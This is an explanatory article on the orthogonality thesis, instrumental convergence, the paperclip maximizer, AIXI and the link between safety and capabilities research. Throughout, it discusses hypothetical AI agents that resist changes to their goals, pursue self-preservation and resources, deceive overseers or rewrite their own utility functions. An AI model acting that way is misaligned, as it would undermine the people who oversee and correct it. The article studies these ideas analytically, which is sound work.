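# The orthogonality thesis and the claim that safety research can be kept separate from capabilities research

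## The two claims and the words they use

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any ultimate goal. A machine far more intelligent than any person might have human welfare as its goal, or it might aim only to count grains of sand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point represents an agent that could exist. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

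The second claim, the separability claim, is that researchers can make AI safer without also making it more capable. Decisions about money and hardware now depend on this claim, because several proposals would reserve part of the computing power at AI companies for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models such a scheme. It starts from a company that puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. In the model, a regulator who fixes the shares before knowing how well safety research works loses little by doing so, unless safety work also advances capability. Gan accepts that it can, and that the two kinds of work are hard to tell apart.

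People easily confuse the two claims because both treat an AI's ability and its aims as separable, and writers use the word "orthogonal" for both. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide for researchers choosing projects, remarks that people often describe safety work as "orthogonal to capabilities work", and lists projects that advance both. The confusion grows when people picture an AI with its reasoning engine and its goal in separate compartments, so that an engineer could swap the goal without changing the engine. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post on the design of general AI systems, presents the thesis in roughly this way, as the assumption that goals and core intelligence can be cleanly separated. If the thesis did mean that, research on goals might well leave intelligence unchanged, but Bostrom's graph only shows which agents could exist, not how any of them is structured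 internally.

### Agents, goals and intelligence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), roughly defines an agent as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Tarsney did not think that a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, was much of an agent on its own. It becomes more like one when a user supplies an objective, the model makes a plan, and software carries it out and reports back what happened. This is now an ordinary way to use language models. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reports that people increasingly have them write and run code or operate websites.

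An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. If a woman saves up for a violin because she loves playing, playing is her final goal and the money is an instrumental one. The orthogonality thesis is only about final goals. Instrumental goals do depend on intelligence, since working out which means serve an end is a large part of what intelligence is for.

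Theorists often write an agent's final goals as a utility function, which gives a number to each way things could turn out. Take a robot for which there are just two outcomes, coffee on the desk (utility 1) and no coffee (utility 0). Suppose the stairs give it a 90 percent chance of delivering the coffee and the lift a 60 percent chance. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

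- stairs: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- lift: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

An agent that maximises expected utility takes the stairs. If the two utilities are swapped, so that no coffee is worth 1 and coffee is worth 0, the stairs have an expected utility of 0.1 and the lift 0.4, so the robot takes the lift. Its knowledge of stairs and lifts is the same in both cases, and equally useful. Much of the appeal of the orthogonality thesis comes from this calculation, though it cannot establish that a larger mind would work the same way. Tarsney argues more generally that maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. He also calls expected utility maximisation a substantive assumption about how an agent chooses, and he doubts the argument that every highly optimised agent must end up choosing that way.

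Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is narrower than the everyday word, which can include wisdom or good judgement about what is worth wanting. He illustrates the difference with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future pleasures and pains, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man might still be very good at getting what he wants, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom defines the word narrowly because predicting what a machine will do requires knowing how good it is at reaching its goals, whether or not those goals are rational.

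Computer scientists tend to use a similar notion. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) adopts a definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This definition is based on success and Bostrom's on skill in reasoning, but neither requires an intelligent agent to have any particular goal. Critics of the thesis dispute whether a definition can fairly leave out such a requirement.

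### The paperclip maximizer

The standard example in this literature is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2003) described it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. In his story, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system. The machine would resist any attempt to change its goal, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

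Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles about AI and mathematics, gives the machine a more exact goal. The machine's utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, so one paperclip lasting a hundred seconds counts as much as two lasting fifty. Of two actions, the machine always prefers the one it expects to produce the higher total. The formula does not include people, and the machine harms them because it can use their atoms to pursue its goal.

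The paperclip maximizer is meant as a thought experiment rather than a forecast. According to *Squiggle Maximizer*, an article on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, paperclips suited the purpose because no one is likely to build such a machine and no one has strong feelings about paperclips. The example describes a highly intelligent machine with a goal that almost everyone finds worthless. A reader who cannot find a contradiction in that description has some reason to accept the orthogonality thesis, at least as a claim about what is conceivable.

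The paperclip story is read in two ways. Many people think somebody told the machine to make paperclips and it obeyed too well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who helped to popularise the example, has since said he meant that the designers gave the machine some other goal, and its internal processes settled on a different one that looks arbitrary from the outside. Stating goals more carefully would address the first problem but would not be enough for the second, because a system may end up pursuing something other than what its makers trained it to pursue.

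### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals may pursue the same instrumental goals. An agent that wants to make paperclips and an agent that wants to calculate decimals of pi would both do better by continuing to exist and getting more resources.

Bostrom lists five such means: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and acquiring resources. Even a modest final goal can give an agent reason to pursue some of them. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each one met the specification. It would stop only if the checking had some downside that the agent cared about, or if it had something better to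 do.

The argument that strange goals are dangerous depends on this idea. The orthogonality thesis would matter little if a machine that wanted paperclips made only a few and did no harm. But something can be useful for most goals without being dangerous to pursue. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that most people pursue money, while few rob banks and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity, so an argument for catastrophe has to show how much power an agent would pursue and at whose expense. Tarsney tried to formalise the idea and found that it has some truth but limited use. In many situations, nobody can rank an agent's options by how much power they give without already knowing something about its final goals, so the idea predicts little in those cases. It predicts more about agents with a real chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

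### How developers make a language model

Most of the evidence on both claims comes from language models, which developers train in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The model gets most of its knowledge of language and the world from this stage. In post-training, developers adjust the parameters further, using sample answers or feedback. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?* that this method is useful because, on complicated language tasks, people find it easier to judge whether an answer is good than to write a good one.

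Pretraining and later training correspond poorly to the intelligence and goal axes of Bostrom's graph, because later training is used to improve skill as well as to teach values. Anthropic describes the post-training of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as intended to produce "an effective assistant" whose behaviour fits the values in the company's published constitution for its models. The heise online news article *AI Safety Report 2026*, on that year's international scientific report on AI safety, notes that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training.

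### Safety research and capabilities research

Harding and Kirk-Giannini count a project as AI safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. For example, a team is doing safety research in this sense if it tests whether a chatbot will give out instructions for making a dangerous chemical, so that the developer can block them before release. They intend the definition to be broad, so that it covers bias and breaches of privacy as well as catastrophes. Alignment research is the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to.

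Capabilities research extends what AI systems can do. For example, a team is doing capabilities research when it finds a better training method that produces a model able to solve harder problems in mathematics and programming. The word "capabilities" overlaps with Bostrom's "intelligence" but is not a synonym. General capabilities are the knowledge, reasoning and skill that raise a model's performance across many tasks. A model could gain a lot of knowledge without getting better at planning.

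The two fields also tend to need different evidence. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI researchers show what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show what nobody can make it do. Mainstream researchers see a score of 99.9 percent on a test as a great success, but alignment researchers learn more from the remaining 0.1 percent, because a claim of safety has to rule out those failures.

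These working definitions classify safety research by its aim and capabilities research by its effect, so one project can be both. *Alignment and capabilities*, a short forum post, gives the example of a chess system. Alignment is commonly defined as getting a system to do what its programmer intends, and the programmer of a chess system intends it to win, so a version that wins more often is both better aligned and more capable. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, another post, calls the division between safety and capabilities research a myth, arguing that advances in safety almost always bring forward the arrival of very capable AI. That claim can only be settled by examining actual research.

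### Why either claim could be true without the other

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes the thesis as a claim about which minds can be designed, not about whether any researcher would want to build a machine that makes paperclips or one that is kind. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence may be possible without being easy to produce, even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligence.

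So the orthogonality thesis could be true and the separability claim false. A baker can find a recipe for bread with almost any combination of sweetness and softness, but adding sugar to sweeten a loaf also softens it. Similarly, an AI design could exist for every pairing of goal and ability, and yet every method researchers have for shaping a model's goals might also make the model more capable.

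The orthogonality thesis could also be false while safety research can still be kept separate from capabilities research. Suppose any mind above a certain level of intelligence comes to care about people. Systems below that level could still do harm, and the team testing the chatbot for dangerous chemistry could still do its work without making the chatbot any cleverer.

The thesis does give a reason to do safety research. Everitt and his colleagues conclude from it that designers have to build in beneficial goals, because they don't expect such goals to appear by themselves as a system gets smarter. But the thesis doesn't settle whether safety research can be kept separate from capabilities research, or even whether to hurry to build superintelligence. In the 2003 paper with the paperclip factories, Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, would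 probably keep overall risk lowest, partly because it could help with other dangers such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology.

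## What the orthogonality thesis asserts, and its versions

People often shorten the orthogonality thesis to the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, which is stronger than what Bostrom wrote. His claim was that an agent with "more or less any" degree of intelligence could "in principle" have "more or less any" final goal. According to the mathematician Häggström (2021), the idea was implicit in Yudkowsky's 2008 work, and Bostrom was the first to formalise it. Since then, people arguing about orthogonality have had at least six different claims in mind, and an objection can refute one without refuting the others.

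### Bostrom's qualifications

The words "in principle" limit the claim to what is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a given combination of intelligence and goal may be hard to produce in practice, whether the goal is arbitrary or respects human beings.

"More or less" leaves room for exceptions. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, take the phrase to mean that the thesis is a guide to what we should typically expect to be possible, rather than an infallible principle. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) Armstrong writes more bluntly in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis "taken literally, is false." One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were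 more intelligent. A Gödel statement for a consistent system of reasoning is a true statement that the system cannot prove. If the agent became that more intelligent being, it would be unable to prove the statement.

Bostrom calls his own three exceptions to the thesis weak. The first is a simple mind with too little memory for complicated goals. The second is an intelligent mind that wants to be stupid, though Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how such a mind could have become intelligent. The third is that a goal may have to be connected to the way an agent makes decisions before it counts as the agent's goal, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. For example, a thermostat with a description of human happiness in its memory does not want people to be happy, because the description has no effect on when it turns on the heating.

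In *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, Cannon (2012) replied that at least two of these three constraints seem strong. Even if he is right, the limits on memory and decision-making mainly rule out simple minds with complicated goals, not the brilliant minds with simple goals that worry people. Armstrong's restated thesis covers only highly intelligent agents, and only goals that are manageably complex and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. It excludes a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that the agent would need twenty years to look up each time.

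### The weak and strong forms

Armstrong's restatement is a careful version of the weak form, the claim that for almost any goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal is possible. Yudkowsky's strong form adds that creating such an agent is no harder than working out how to achieve its goal.

Arbital's article on the thesis explains the difference by imagining aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble earning the money. We would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and search for a plan with a high number, while still growing and eating food. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to solve the same problem. According to the strong form, it could do so at least as well as an agent motivated by money, without being more complicated or less efficient.

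The strong form would be false if, for example, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and this blind spot made it less intelligent than an agent working for pay. Yudkowsky also accepts that the strong form is in doubt if some goals are especially hard to keep or to pass on to a successor. Treating these problems as part of the difficulty of the goal itself would have made the strong form true by definition.

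Miller and colleagues use "weak" and "strong" differently, to describe how far the thesis depends on an agent's environment. Their weak thesis, which they accept, is that for almost any pairing of intelligence and goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. Their strong thesis, which they reject, is that almost any pairing is compatible in every environment.

In one example from Miller and colleagues, a villain can scan an agent's utility function and threatens to shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless it adopts a different utility function. Judged by its old goal, the agent's best move may be to change its goal. Whether it sees this depends on how intelligent it is, so its intelligence affects which goal it ends up with. An agent much more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason to change. But if agents compete so fiercely that a slight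 disadvantage is fatal, Miller and colleagues expect that, under certain plausible conditions, each will give up almost all of its original goal for one that helps it survive. This does not refute Yudkowsky's strong form, because punishing agents for wanting paperclips does not make a paperclip maximizer any harder to design.

### Claims about real systems and about change

The likelihood claim is that a real system's intelligence is little help in predicting its goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, criticizes people for arguing that unfriendly AI is possible and then talking as if they had shown that it was likely. It distinguishes the moderate view that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI from the extreme view that intelligence and goals are almost entirely independent, which would make friendly AI very unlikely.

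In the post's first poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. Some people in the first poll may have meant only that neither logically implies the other, and a comment under the second probably discouraged people from choosing the statistical answer. With these problems and so few respondents, the polls don't show which reading is more common. The name encourages the statistical reading, since many people understand "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In his paper, Armstrong writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, which could mean either that few combinations are impossible or that no combination is much more likely than another.

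Critics sometimes attack a stronger claim than Bostrom's. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, which the paper equates with the orthogonality thesis. It argues that evolved intelligence is tied to values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. That may be a good reason to doubt the likelihood claim, at least for evolved minds. But it doesn't affect the weak form, because a mind whose knowledge and values were thoroughly interdependent would still be a point on Bostrom's graph.

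The sixth claim is that an agent's final goals stay fixed as its intelligence grows. Reflective stability is an agent's tendency to keep its goals when it can examine and change them. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist, but denies that we should expect a self-improving AI to keep a simple goal it picked up in training. Bostrom thinks agents usually have a reason to keep their final goals, since an agent that stops wanting paperclips will probably make fewer of them. He argues for this separately from the orthogonality thesis and allows exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win the trust of others, to become more compassionate, or to save memory by deleting a part of its utility function that will almost never matter.

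| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak form | For almost any goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal is possible | A wide range of manageable goals that no highly intelligent agent could have |
| Strong form (Yudkowsky) | Such an agent is no harder to realise than its goal is to work out how to achieve | A goal that is easy to work out how to achieve, but that an agent could have only at some extra cost in complexity, efficiency or self-knowledge |
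| Weak thesis of Miller and colleagues | Almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible in some environment | A wide range of pairings that are incompatible in every environment |
| Strong thesis of Miller and colleagues | Almost any pairing is compatible in every environment | One environment that pushes intelligent agents out of a wide range of goals |
| Likelihood claim | Intelligence tells us little about which goals real systems will end up with | Evidence that the more intelligent systems people build tend to have particular goals |
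| Fixed goals | Final goals stay the same as intelligence grows | Agents that regularly change their final goals as they become more intelligent |

A single strange goal that is incompatible with high intelligence would not refute the weak form, which claims only that almost any goal is compatible with it. Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a critic has to show that an agent needs specific final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities.

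### Three difficult cases

Yudkowsky's forms of the thesis do not cover impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. They only claim that a capable agent could have a goal if somebody could work out how to pursue it. Armstrong thinks an agent can also have an impossible goal. His example is an agent that wants to disprove, within classical logic, the rule that "if P then Q" and "P" together imply "Q". It would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. This example fits Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill in reasoning better than it fits Armstrong's own, which depends on whether an agent achieves its goals.

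Yudkowsky's second example is a goal that has no obvious contradiction but is still hopeless to pursue. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any file into a string of 512 ones and zeros, called a hash. Changing the file even slightly gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a file with a chosen hash. Suppose an agent wants the hash of a digital description of the entire universe to be zero as often as possible. If hashes behave like random strings, each state of the universe has about one chance in 10<sup>154</sup> of giving zero, and the agent has no way to bring about the states that do. It could be a superb reasoner and still fail. This doesn't refute the strong form, because a human paid to pursue the same goal would fail too.

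The last case is an agent design, AIXI-tl, rather than a goal. AIXI-tl is a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal, and it can only care about direct functions of its own sensory data. If its designers rewarded it for making huge diamonds, it would make them for as long as that was the best way to get the reward, but it would not care about the diamonds. Yudkowsky says it would be hard to rework the design so that it did. This does not count against the weak form, which requires only that at least one possible agent has the goal. It would matter for the likelihood claim if people could build highly intelligent systems only on this pattern, because we could then infer a lot about a system's goals from its high intelligence.

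### What the thesis leaves open

The thesis does not imply that AI will be hostile, because if almost any goal can go with high intelligence, concern for people can too. Tarsney describes it as roughly the claim that training a very intelligent system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. To conclude that such a system would be dangerous, one also needs instrumental convergence and some view of which goals are likely.

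The thesis also does not imply that morality is relative. If it were an objective fact that people matter more than paperclips, a paperclip maximizer would not dispute it. The machine would calculate how many paperclips each action leads to, and moral facts would not change the result. Yudkowsky concludes that we could not learn from the machine's behavior which goals are justified. Some philosophers would object to this description of the machine because they think that anyone who really understood the moral facts would be motivated by them.

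The thesis allows some goals to be much more probable than others. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a machine that only calculates digits of pi than one that values human welfare. Dung notes that the thesis could be true even if superintelligences were very likely to be moral, since it requires only that immoral ones are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests this could happen because nearly all developers want their systems to be compatible with human life, and giving a system such goals may not be much harder than giving it any others. The post also gives the example of a research paper that cites Bostrom for the statement that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary", which he did not claim.

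Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence's behavior could be predicted to some extent. If its designers were competent, we could expect it to pursue the goal they gave it. If it were a digital copy of a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives. Even when we know almost nothing about an agent's final goals, instrumental convergence gives us some idea of what it will try to do.

### Two conclusions for policy

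Yudkowsky cares about the thesis because of its practical implications. He concludes from it that it is possible to build a nice AI, but also possible to botch the attempt, and that a botched AI will not automatically decide to be nice. He is arguing against people who think the outcome is inevitable. Some expect any AI to end up caring only about its own survival, while others expect a paperclip maximizer to reconsider its goal, reject it as stupid and start to value all thinking beings.

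The weak form implies that a nice AI is possible, provided that an agent could work out how to pursue niceness. Yudkowsky again uses payment as the test, asking whether you could explain what being nice to a person involves if a billion dollars depended on it.

The conclusion about a botched AI depends on what "automatically" means. If it means only that nothing guarantees the AI will correct itself, the weak form is enough, because it allows for highly intelligent agents that are not nice. Concluding that the AI will keep its bad goal also requires the claim that goals stay fixed. The first reading already gives developers a reason for care, since they could not count on a more intelligent system to repair their mistakes.

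Even the hopeful conclusion could fail in practice. According to Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano assigns significant probability to only certain goals being stable in a powerful AI that can examine and change itself. Goals that are friendly to people might not be among them. One possible reason is that when such a system retrains itself, it may be able to check properly only for goals about its own sensory data. A nice AI might then stop being nice as it became more powerful, and a botched one would still have no tendency to become nice.

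## Arguments that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal

No one has observed a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, so defenders of the weak form have to argue for it indirectly. Some argue that being intelligent doesn't give an agent any particular goal. Others write a formula for a very intelligent agent and show that nearly any goal can be inserted into it.

### The space of possible minds

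Bostrom imagines a space containing every possible mind, with similar minds close together. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close together in this space, however different they seem to us, because their brains have the same types of neuron in the same layers. All human minds form one small cluster, and an AI could be almost anywhere else. Even an alien would have evolved, so we could guess that it wanted food and avoided injury, but an artificial mind need not care about either.

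Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes this argument using the number of possible minds. If it takes a million ones and zeros to write down a mind's design, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible designs. Each one is another chance for some mind to want paperclips, which would disprove the claim that no mind wants them. It concludes that a claim about all possible AIs is much more doubtful than a claim about at least one.

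Arbital admits that the argument from the number of possible mind designs works equally well for any other property of a mind. It would support the claim that some superintelligence cannot count to three, which is hard to believe. The chances that different designs have a property are not independent, because a single fact can rule out all of them. There are infinitely many triangles on a flat surface, for example, but none has angles that add up to 200 degrees. Similarly, if high intelligence were incompatible with wanting paperclips, no design would combine them, however many there were. So the number of possible designs does not prove the weak form of the thesis, though it gives us reason to ask critics why high intelligence would be incompatible with such a goal.

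The argument is more useful as a warning against assuming that other minds resemble ours. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists presumably never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky notes that some people say strange minds are not minds "by definition", which doesn't show that they would be impossible to build.

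### Hume on belief and desire

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot make anyone act. A woman who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) quotes his best-known statement of the idea: "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. Greater intelligence gives an agent more accurate beliefs and better reasoning.
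2. Beliefs and reasoning cannot produce a final goal unless the agent already has some desire.
3. So greater intelligence does not, by itself, give an agent any particular final goal.

Everitt and colleagues infer that a highly intelligent machine would use its intelligence to achieve its goals rather than conclude that they were pointless. This doesn't establish even the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, because there could be goals that no intelligent agent can have even if intelligence brings no goal with it. Bostrom uses Hume only to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, perhaps about morality, that would change what it wants.

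Bostrom also describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate on their own:

- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, much as a smoker's craving can defeat her belief that she should quit.
- An agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. It could be superb at engineering and forecasting and never form a view about what is good.
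- Engineers might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, and still be able to make it pursue any goal they liked.

The last of these comes close to assuming what Bostrom wants to show. The other two are more useful, because a critic would have to explain why every highly intelligent agent must have the motivating beliefs and why no other desire could outweigh them.

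Arbital relies on a different idea of Hume's, that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is. "The sun is shining" does not imply "I ought to go outside" without a further premise, such as "it is better to be warm than cold". Arbital's argument requires only that we can answer some factual questions, such as "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" and "Which plan would produce the most?", without answering any questions about value. A paperclip maximizer would only have to answer questions like these and carry out the plan that produces the most paperclips. This argument supports the weak form more directly, because it describes how such an agent could work. But it doesn't show that any machine could answer the questions well enough to count as highly intelligent.

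### A formula that works for almost any goal

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power. It repeatedly takes an action and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It chooses its actions as follows:

1. It considers every hypothesis about its environment that a computer program could express. Each one predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from any series of actions.
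2. It gives each hypothesis *h* a starting weight of 2<sup>−K(h)</sup>, where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. A 10-bit hypothesis starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit one.
3. As observations come in, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted them well.
4. For each plan, it calculates the total reward it would expect under each hypothesis, multiplies that by the hypothesis's weight, and adds up the results.
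5. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest total, and then repeats the process.

At the start, before any observations, AIXI picks the plan that maximises

Σ<sub>h</sub> 2<sup>−K(h)</sup> × E<sub>h</sub>[r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>]

Here r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>m</sub> are the rewards at each step of the agent's life, E<sub>h</sub> is the expected value if hypothesis *h* is true, and Σ<sub>h</sub> is the sum over all hypotheses. The standard formula, which *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives in full, also gives later rewards less weight.

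Only the part in square brackets describes what the agent is trying to get. We can replace it with u(history), where u is a utility function that scores every possible sequence of actions and observations. The agent then has a different goal, but it considers the same hypotheses and gives them the same starting weights. The forum post *universal agents and utility functions* makes this replacement. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a best plan exists for any continuous utility function. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if events far enough in the future can make only a tiny difference to its value.

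Some goals have no best plan. Suppose an agent gets a single reward, the first time it presses a button, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it presses at step t. It would get 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Pressing one step later always earns more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. This is only a small exception to the thesis, because an agent that pressed the button at step 1,000 would still get 0.999.

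The constructive argument is that AIXI is extremely intelligent, and that its formula still works with almost any other goal. If so, extremely intelligent agents with almost any goal exist, at least as mathematical objects. Arbital points out that this refutes the claim that all possible minds must end up with the same values. This argument is better than the one from the size of mind space because it identifies particular agents.

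It still doesn't establish the weak form for machines that could exist. Like AIXI-tl, Wyeth and Hutter's agent is limited because its utility function covers only its own actions and observations. Making it want paperclips themselves would require a way to identify them in whatever model of the world it came to use. AIXI also treats itself as separate from its environment, so it might drop an anvil on itself, according to *intuitive explanation of aixi*. Nor is it guaranteed to be good at achieving its goals, since a bad choice of starting weights can prevent it from ever learning to act optimally, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

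The biggest gap is that no computer can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no finite amount of computation can even approximate it. They also describe a version that gets within any chosen margin of the best expected reward and is "limit computable", meaning that a program could keep revising its answer until it settled on the right one. But in general, nobody could tell when it had settled. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes existing algorithms that approximate AIXI as still impractical.

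Researchers have also designed idealised agents that can reason about and modify themselves, and whose designers can choose any utility function. These designs are very inefficient. According to Arbital, the most recent one as of early 2017 needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements it considered. Arbital argues that someone who thinks all AIs will value life must therefore claim that researchers could make such an algorithm efficient for protecting life but not for making paperclips. That difference would be surprising, but nobody has proved that it doesn't exist.

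### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong tries to extend the thesis from idealised agents to ones that people could build. In his 2013 paper, he asks what someone who denied the thesis would have to believe, and argues that these beliefs are implausible.

He first considers which agents could exist in our universe, whether or not people could build them. He imagines giving some goal G to a being with AIXI's impossible resources and asking it to design a realistic machine that would pursue G as effectively as possible. He says this machine would be a highly intelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies that such an agent can exist must believe that this being would fail, that a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would also fail, and that neither evolution nor any pattern of rewards could produce such an agent.

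The thought experiment doesn't settle the question, because the most effective possible machine with goal G might still be mediocre. Armstrong also says that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must think a rich and highly motivated human society could not itself achieve G, which he finds contrary to everything we know about human nature. But people might work towards G only because of a threat or a payment. Armstrong counts anything that reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points as having a goal, so for him this society has goal G, but G would not be its final goal in Bostrom's sense.

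The second step is about AI with roughly human abilities. If designers gave an AI an explicit utility function, they could replace it with a different one. For other designs, Armstrong starts from the variety of human goals. Scientists alone have ranged from humanitarians such as Darwin to Shirō Ishii, whom he lists among the few who showed genuinely evil behaviour. He argues that if AI can be like us, people could build one with any goal a human has had.

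He then adds goals that people pursue only because they have to. Someone with a gun to their head will do almost anything, without becoming more or less intelligent. Programmers could build a similar threat into an AI by having a simple part measure progress towards G and threaten to erase an intelligent part that wants to survive. The whole system would then work towards G. Armstrong concludes that people could almost certainly build a human-level AI with any goal that humans can understand. His argument is convincing if having a goal means reliably working towards it, but the intelligent part of this AI still wants only to survive.

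The third step is about superintelligence, where Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable. He considers two ways it could fail. There might be large categories of goals that no superintelligence built by people could have, which he calls incompleteness. Or all such superintelligences might end up with one of a small set of goals, which he calls convergence. If convergence were true, designers who wanted a superintelligence with a goal outside that set would fail, even if they knew about the problem and tried everything to prevent it. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

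Armstrong's best argument uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what would happen if it took various actions, and then choose the one that best achieved G. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. So anyone who denies the thesis has to say that nobody could build an oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions. A denier could reply that a system that good at prediction might have its own goals and shape its answers to suit them, but would then have to say that every possible oracle does this. Armstrong adds that deniers must also believe a superintelligence could always trick its overseers, however careful they were.

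Armstrong accepts that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness than against convergence. He also says they do not "prove" the thesis for agents we could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

### Gandhi and the pill

Arbital uses a story about Gandhi to answer the objection that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer might examine its goal and replace it. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to be murdered, and he expects that he would murder people if he took it. A paperclip maximizer would refuse a new goal for the same kind of reason. The argument assumes that the agent judges its options by its present goal and can foresee what changing the goal would do.

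Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that both premises are necessary. They imagine a chess-playing agent that gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function to assign 1 to every situation. To see how different agents would respond, suppose each step counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, so that a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10. Suppose also that playing properly yields an average reward of 0.5 per step, and that an agent that had stopped caring about chess would get 0.1.

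| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Value of rewriting | Value of playing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have then | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, without foreseeing that it will play differently | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, foreseeing that it will play differently | 1 | 5 |

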